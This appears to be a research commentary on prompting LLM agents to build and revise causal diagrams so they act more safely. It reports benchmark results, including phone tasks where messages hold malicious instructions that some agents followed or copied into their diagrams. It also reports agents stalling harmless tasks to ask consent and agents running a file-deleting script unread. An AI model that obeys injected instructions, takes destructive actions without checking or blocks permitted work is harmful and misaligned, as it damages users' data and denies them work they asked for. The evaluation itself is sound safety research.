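Revision matters most in the phone benchmark, where the danger often appears only after the agent has opened a message. In the other two benchmarks, the danger is usually visible in the original request. On RedCode-Exec, the method also raised refusal rates for the other three models, including from 26.0% to 48.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 42.3% to 50.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o fell from 54.2% to 41.8%.

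On ten phone tasks in which a message or post contained malicious instructions, GPT-4o resisted seven with the diagram and one with the safety prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only one even with the diagram, and Qwen2.5-72B did no better with the diagram than without it. Both Gemini and Qwen sometimes added nodes from the attacker's instructions to the diagram.

The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. But using GPT-4o mini to build the diagrams halved the cost on RedCode-Exec without reducing refusals. Agents also completed fewer harmless tasks in some tests, often because they stopped to ask for consent before reading a message.

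### Causal structure or extra thought

These gains do not show that the causal structure helps. The instructions for building and using the diagram repeatedly tell the model to look for risks and harmful consequences, and it might do as well with a plain list of those risks and consequences. A direct test would keep the nodes but delete or shuffle the arrows. The ablation in the table is not such a test, because both versions of the diagram have arrows.

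The ablation suggests that repeated attention to risk is important. On MobileSafetyBench, the unrevised diagram accounts for about 11 points of the 54-point gain over the safety prompt, and revision accounts for the other 43. At each revision, the model must describe anything in the latest observation that might be dangerous. The method does not use the diagram to compute an optimal policy, test for incentives or work out the effect of an intervention, which are the uses that distinguish a causal influence diagram from other ways of writing down a plan.

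Prompts without diagrams can also make agents more careful. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models on 90 computer tasks that an agent should question or handle with care. In one task, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contained two scripts, and agents often guessed from the names and ran the one that deletes every file. On average, the models set out to do something undesirable in 80.8% of tasks, with rates ranging from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Asking them to consider the context or reflect before acting lowered the rate, but substantial risk remained.

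Shayegani and colleagues call this behaviour "blind goal-directedness", which differs from the quantity that Everitt and colleagues measured. An agent that runs a script without reading it follows its instructions too readily, while one that measures each block only once puts in too little effort. Both failures may come from acting before checking.

The best evidence that the diagram's arrows help comes from the examples with malicious messages. In one, the diagram linked checking the latest post to completing the task, so the agent stopped after checking it and ignored the instructions in the post. A written plan with a clear stopping point might have worked equally well. On the present evidence, most of the benefit probably comes from making the model reason about consequences at every step, and how much the causal structure adds is unknown.
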